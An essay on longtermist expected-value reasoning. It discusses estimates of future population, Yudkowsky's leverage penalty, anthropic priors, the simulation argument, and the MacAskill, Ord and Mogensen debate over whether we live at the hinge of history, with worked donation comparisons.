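*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) starts with Earth, which should stay habitable for about a billion years. At only a billion people per century, 10¹⁶ more people could live here. Settling a thousandth of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars could raise the total to 10²⁴, and MacAskill cites an estimate that eight billion other galaxies are within reach. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a blog post about charities concerned with AI risk, discusses a figure of 10⁵⁴. Yudkowsky uses 10⁸⁰ centuries of life as a stand-in, copied from the number of atoms in the galaxies we could reach, because his argument didn't need an exact figure.

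| Estimate | Lives still to come | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| A thousandth of the Milky Way's stars | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The same share of eight billion other galaxies | about 10³⁴ | about 10²⁸ |
| The figure in *Stop Adding Zeroes* | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁴⁸ |
| Yudkowsky's stand-in | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁷⁴ |

With numbers this large, an argument for a charity can survive almost any doubt about whether the charity achieves anything. *Stop Adding Zeroes* quotes a critic, Matthews, who doubts that anyone can tell a charity that cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ from one that cuts it by far less. If 10⁵⁴ lives are at stake, a cut of 10⁻¹⁷ saves 10³⁷ lives in expectation, but a cut of 10⁻⁶⁵ saves only a hundred-billionth of one. The post agrees that arguing from such tiny chances is shaky, but replies that people who work on AI risk seldom do it. Yudkowsky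 has said that they shouldn't, and promised to disown any fundraising argument for his own institute that relied on a chance of success below 1 in 2,000.

Several of the discounts that protect you from the mugger have little effect on claims about the far future. A simplicity prior doesn't penalise the stars, because the simplest theories that fit our observations already include them. On the earlier assumption that a life takes 10²⁵ steps to compute, 10⁸⁰ lives would take 10¹⁰⁵ steps, far fewer than the 10¹²⁰ assumed for the ordinary world. You also don't have to trust fundraisers about the number of stars, though they may exaggerate what their charity can do.

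A stronger reason for doubt is that a long future requires the risk of extinction to fall. MacAskill points out that if the risk is high and stays high, we can't expect a long future, and the argument that reducing the risk has enormous value fails. Suppose humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in every century. If it survives this one, it can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by an amount *d* therefore adds *d*/*r* centuries to the expected future. Removing this century's risk completely would add just one century, whether *r* is 1 percent or 1 in 6. With ten billion people per century, that is 10¹⁰ lives. To get the figures in the table, you have to believe that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives.

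### Evidence that you are an early human

That belief puts people alive today in an extraordinary position, and this is where the leverage penalty applies. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky works it out for a future of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far, for no more than a century or so each, and he treats them as jointly responsible for everything that follows. With his allowance of ten weighty decisions per life, the chance that a randomly chosen agent belongs to a group with so much responsibility is at most

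10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸.

Overcoming a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ takes about 226 bits of evidence. By the same formula, a claim about a future of 10²⁴ lives takes 40 bits, and one about a future of 10¹⁶ lives takes 13.

Yudkowsky thinks you already have the 226 bits of evidence. In the universe he describes, only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life belong to people with organic bodies on the planet where life began. When you look around your room and consult your memories, you have experiences that hardly anyone else in that universe would have, and they favour your being an early human over being somebody else by about 10⁶⁹ to 1. He treats the mugger's offer differently because no human experience is rare enough to single out one person among 3↑↑↑3. He adds that if you dismiss such evidence because most people who feel important are deluded, you should also doubt that you live on Earth, since real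 Earthlings are so rare.

His argument shows which inhabitant of a vast universe you are, but not that the universe will ever have that many inhabitants. Suppose that, before taking your own position into account, you think it equally likely that humanity will end with the 10¹¹ people who have lived so far or that *N* more people will follow. As with the mugger's promise, self-sampling caps the expected number of future people at about 10¹¹, however large *N* is, while self-indication leaves it at *N*/2. Under self-sampling, the experience that convinced you that you were an early human also convinces you that few people will come after you.

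The self-sampling answer has an odd consequence. If a fair coin will decide tomorrow whether humanity dies out or goes on to produce 10¹⁶ more people, self-sampling makes extinction about 100,000 times as likely as survival, even though you know the coin is fair. A physicist could suspect an error in the equations for dark energy, but the coin example has no theory to doubt. Anyone who uses this discount to dismiss the far future has to accept that their own early birth is strong evidence of how the coin will land.

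### Is 166 bits a lot?

Karnofsky's formula shrinks large estimates towards a prior for how much good an action usually does. A writer paid by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on LessWrong that the formula defeats the case for preventing extinction only if the prior assigns almost no probability to success.

The reply uses asteroids as an example. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century. If every such impact would kill everyone, preventing all of them for a century saves about 10,000 present lives and a millionth of humanity's future in expectation. Astronomers spent roughly 100 million dollars on surveys that ruled out an imminent impact. In expectation, they saved about one present life and 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's future for each 10,000 dollars.

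The writer compares this with foreign aid that saves one life per 1,000 dollars, or ten lives for the same 10,000 dollars. The surveys match it if a 10⁻¹⁰ share of the future is worth about nine lives, which would make the whole future worth about 90 billion lives. That is roughly nine times the number of people the calculation assumes are alive now. On these figures, the case requires only that the future contain several times as many people as the present, even without galaxies or computer simulations.

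The writer also tries a heavy-tailed prior, under which the chance that a million dollars saves more than *x* lives falls as 1/*x*^1.5, starting from ten lives. The chance of saving at least 1,000 lives, which the best aid charities claim to do, is then 1 in 1,000, and the chance of saving at least 100,000 is 1 in a million. Anyone who trusts the aid charities has already accepted a claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000. Saving 100,000 lives is 100 times as large a payoff but has a prior 1,000 times lower, so a donor needs evidence only about ten times as strong to value the two claims equally.

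In the comments, Yudkowsky considered a scenario where you affect 10⁵⁰ future lives. The leverage prior is then about 10⁻⁵⁰, and he wrote that overcoming it takes "just 166 bits of evidence". A reader replied that 166 completely independent bits were a lot to ask of a novel argument, and that "just" was a strange word to use. Yudkowsky conceded that the word was strange. He said he had meant only that 166 bits were not literally impossible to obtain, unlike the evidence needed to support a claim of influence over 3↑↑↑3 lives.

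He also warned against allowing for human error in the evidence but not in the prior. With human error, you can't get 166 bits of evidence, because people have gone mad and imagined less likely things in far fewer than 10⁵⁰ attempts. But a person who could be that wrong about the evidence could also be wrong about the prior, so it is inconsistent to take 10⁻⁵⁰ at face value.

The two of them seem to have had different evidence in mind. People can see for themselves that they are living on Earth early in its history, and if the universe really will have 10⁵⁰ inhabitants, that observation supplies those 166 bits. The reader was talking about evidence that a proposed project would save the future. That evidence comes from arguments and other people's reports, where the risk of error limits a likelihood ratio to perhaps a million to one, or 20 bits. This would be far too little if the project's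 probability of success started at 10⁻⁵⁰, but it may be enough if nearly all the improbability lies in being an early human.

### Copies of early humans

You can tell from seeing a room that you are not a citizen of some distant galaxy, but not that the room is real. Future people might run *ancestor simulations*, detailed computer models of early history whose inhabitants have experiences like ours. Yudkowsky considers a case with 10²⁰ simulated early humans for every real one. Your expected influence would then be 10²⁰ times smaller. Dividing 10⁸⁰ centuries among 10¹¹ people gives 10⁶⁹ each, and this reduction would leave about 10⁴⁹ centuries, still far more than anyone could provide for people alive today.

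But a larger future also has room for more simulations. Suppose *N* lives are still to come, and a fraction *f* of them will be simulated early human lives. There will then be *fN* simulated early humans and 10¹¹ real ones, so your chance of being real is about 10¹¹/(*fN*). If you are real, humanity's choices affect *N* lives. If you are simulated, assume that they affect no distant future at all, because the simulation will soon stop. The expected number of future lives at stake is then

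*N* × 10¹¹/(*fN*) = 10¹¹/*f*.

Because *N* cancels out, the expected number of future lives at stake is the same whether the future could hold 10²⁴ lives or 10⁸⁰. If one future life in a thousand is a simulated early human life, that expected number is 10¹⁴.

The value of helping people today doesn't shrink in the same way. If you give a hungry man a meal, he gets it whether the two of you are real or simulated, and if all your copies act as you do, every copy of him gets one too. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues for this reason that the simulation hypothesis lowers the value of affecting the far future.

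The effect holds even if you think such simulations are unlikely. Suppose you initially give them a 1 percent chance, *f* is one in a thousand if they happen, and *N* is 10²⁴ either way. Experiences like yours are then ten billion times as common in a future with simulations as in one without, so you should become almost certain that somebody runs them. Self-sampling and self-indication both give this result, because the two futures have the same population. Your initial doubt raises the number of lives at stake only from 10¹⁴ to about 10¹⁶.

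That is still a great many lives, and the limit depends on *f*, which nobody knows. If our descendants devote one part in 10⁴⁰ of their resources to simulating their ancestors, the argument hardly reduces the stakes. It also assumes that simulated people are conscious. Yudkowsky says that someone can apply a leverage penalty without believing in simulations when the stakes are only 10⁸⁰. But in his comments on LessWrong, he suggested that someone who applied the penalty and saw moderate evidence for a charity's importance would find a simulation the most likely explanation. He drew the deliberately silly conclusion that, if the simulators care most about certain scenes, an effective charity should make those scenes pleasant, for instance by paying for better meals at decision theory conferences.

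MacAskill used a related argument in an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He argued that our descendants would probably study the most decisive period in history more than any other, so if you seem to be living in it, you are more likely to be in a simulation. But he was reluctant to change his mind much on that basis. When someone concludes that they live at the most important moment ever, he thinks weak arguments are a more ordinary explanation.

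### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011, "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill doubts this. He measures a person's influence by the expected good that person could do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. He then considers the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

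MacAskill sets the prior by self-sampling. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 10⁶/10²⁴, or 10⁻¹⁸. If there are only 10¹⁴, it is 10⁻⁸. Getting from 10⁻⁸ to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. MacAskill notes that a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance has a ratio of about 3, and that statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. He says the case for the hinge of history consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened yet.

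He also calls the claim "fishy", which is different from improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, but if you deal the pack in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. In the same way, someone who seems to be living at the most important moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. People have thought this about their own time before, as when the philosopher Li Si, in ancient China, urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

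To quantify this suspicion, MacAskill's 2019 post assumes that people at the real hinge would certainly see apparent evidence for it, and that people in any other century would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 for any given century to a posterior of about 1 in 1,000. After allowing for some ways our time really is unusual, he puts his credence between 0.1 and 1 percent, and calls that range made-up and unstable.

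### Why early people may matter more

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a long future. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. If we knew that 10²⁴ people would follow us, preventing extinction would not be urgent. Mogensen would therefore require only that the *expected* future population be astronomical, which allows for a serious chance that we are the last generation.

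This change greatly raises the prior. If you don't know the future population, your chance of being among the million most influential people is the average of 10⁶/*N* over the possible values of *N*, and small values contribute most to that average. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when MacAskill wrote are the last, that possibility alone adds 0.1 × 10⁶/(7.7 × 10⁹), or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above his 10⁻¹⁸.

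MacAskill's original post had used the average population by mistake. He multiplied a trillion years by a 0.01 percent chance of lasting that long, got an expected million centuries and took 1 in a million as the prior for this century. In March 2020 he corrected this, explaining that the prior of 1/*n* applies only if civilisation lasts *n* centuries, and that he wanted to assess the combined claim that we are at the most influential time *and* have an enormous future ahead. Mogensen's correction doesn't change the prior for that combined claim, because the extra probability comes from worlds in which humanity dies out. But it matters when deciding whether to prevent extinction, since in those worlds somebody may have had the chance to save an enormous future and failed.

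In his reply to the 2019 post, Toby Ord thinks the prior should favour early times over late ones, because an early extinction or *lock-in* rules out a later one. A lock-in is an event after which one set of values controls the future for good. Ord prefers a variant of Laplace's rule of succession that gives such an event a chance of about 1/(2*n*) in the next period if it hasn't happened in the first *n*. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 4,000. Ord would rather count lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance about 1 in 40.

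The table applies MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 to each prior.

| Prior | Credence before the evidence | Credence after evidence of 100 to 1 | Evidence needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, with 10²⁴ people to come | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 57 bits |
| MacAskill, with 10¹⁴ people to come | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in a million | 23 bits |
| MacAskill's 2019 post, counting centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 bits |
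| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 4,000 | 2.4 percent | 9 bits |
| Ord, counting lives | 1 in 40 | 72 percent | 2 bits |

The choice of prior therefore matters far more than any evidence either of them discusses. Ord claims only that the available evidence could easily raise his prior of 1 in 40 above 10 percent. He adds that you needn't be sure he is right. If you give his prior a weight of one tenth, your own is still at least 1 in 400.

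MacAskill observed that he and Ord are partly answering different questions. Ord estimates the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill estimates the chance that we are the people with the most influence over the future. A decisive event could happen without anyone alive knowing how to affect it. MacAskill also objects that Ord's rule depends on when you start counting, since the first *n* periods could begin with civilisation, our species or the first mammals. He thinks the rule fails for other superlatives too. Laplace's original rule would give the first person ever born an even chance of being the strongest person ever to live, even if they knew that billions would follow.

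Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He thinks MacAskill's prior proves too much, because if it makes a decisive century almost impossible, it also makes extinction in the next century almost impossible, and nobody can infer that from their place in history. This seems a sound objection to using a uniform prior for such events, but it doesn't show that Ord's figure is correct. Another participant averaged over several simple patterns of influence and got about 2 percent for the next ten centuries combined.

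MacAskill accepts that earlier people may have more influence, but he thinks the case for this should rest on evidence about our time, not on the prior. We live on a single planet, so one group can still affect everybody. We also live during unusually fast growth, which can't last. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. He thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but not necessarily now. People in 1600 knew too little to help the distant future, and our descendants will probably know much more than we do. If so, it might be better to save money for them to use, since at a 5 percent annual return it would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. Mogensen replies that this argument makes us the most influential generation so far, which should also be unlikely under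 self-sampling.

The same issue determines how closely MacAskill's argument is tied to the doomsday argument. He says his argument is not merely a version of that one, and refers to earlier work by Mogensen. Self-indication, which MacAskill accepts, cancels the factor of 1/*N* behind the doomsday argument. But if influence is unrelated to birth order, being among the million most influential people adds a second factor of 10⁶/*N*, and self-indication cancels only the first. Anyone convinced of their own great influence should then still expect a small future. If the most influential people must be born early, the second factor largely disappears, because someone who knows they were born early already has a good chance of being influential.

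### What one donor can do

The leverage so far has belonged to humanity or a large group, but Yudkowsky also considers a single donor, one of 10,000 people who make a major contribution to a project that ends up saving the galaxies. Early humans outnumber such donors ten million to one, so believing you are one of these donors takes 23 bits of evidence on top of the 226 for being an early human. He thinks the memory of visiting a charity's donation page easily provides those 23 bits.

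That memory is good evidence that you gave money, but not that the project works. You need separate evidence for how much the project reduces the risk, and Karnofsky's doubts about rough estimates apply to that figure. Suppose a project costs a billion dollars and cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000. If each dollar contributes equally, a five-dollar donation cuts the risk by 5 × 10⁻¹². The value of the donation depends on how many future lives you think are at stake.

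| Assumption about the future | Future lives at stake | Value of five dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of the Milky Way's stars, at face value | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10¹² lives |
| Earth alone, at face value | 10¹⁶ | 50,000 lives |
| A 1 percent chance of simulations, with *f* at one in a thousand | about 10¹⁶ | about 50,000 lives |
| The same 1 percent risk in every century | 10¹² | 5 lives |
| Self-sampling, with even odds on a large future | 10¹¹ | half a life |
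| The same 1 in 6 risk in every century | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.3 lives |

Every figure is well above the thousandth of a life that five dollars would otherwise save, including those that assume a constant risk or a self-sampling discount. But they all assume that a billion dollars buys a cut of 1 in 1,000. If it buys a cut of only one in a billion, five dollars is worth 0.05 lives when we count only lives on Earth and apply no discount, but about half a millionth of a life with the self-sampling discount.

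With 10¹¹ future lives at stake, a billion dollars has to cut the risk of extinction by at least two in a million to match a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. The asteroid surveys cost about a tenth of that billion and dealt with a risk of about one in a million, so on these figures they did five times as much good per dollar as the charity. That assumes every large impact would kill everyone. MacAskill doubts it, because many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are numerous, widespread and able to prepare. If only one such impact in five would end humanity, the surveys do no better than the charity.
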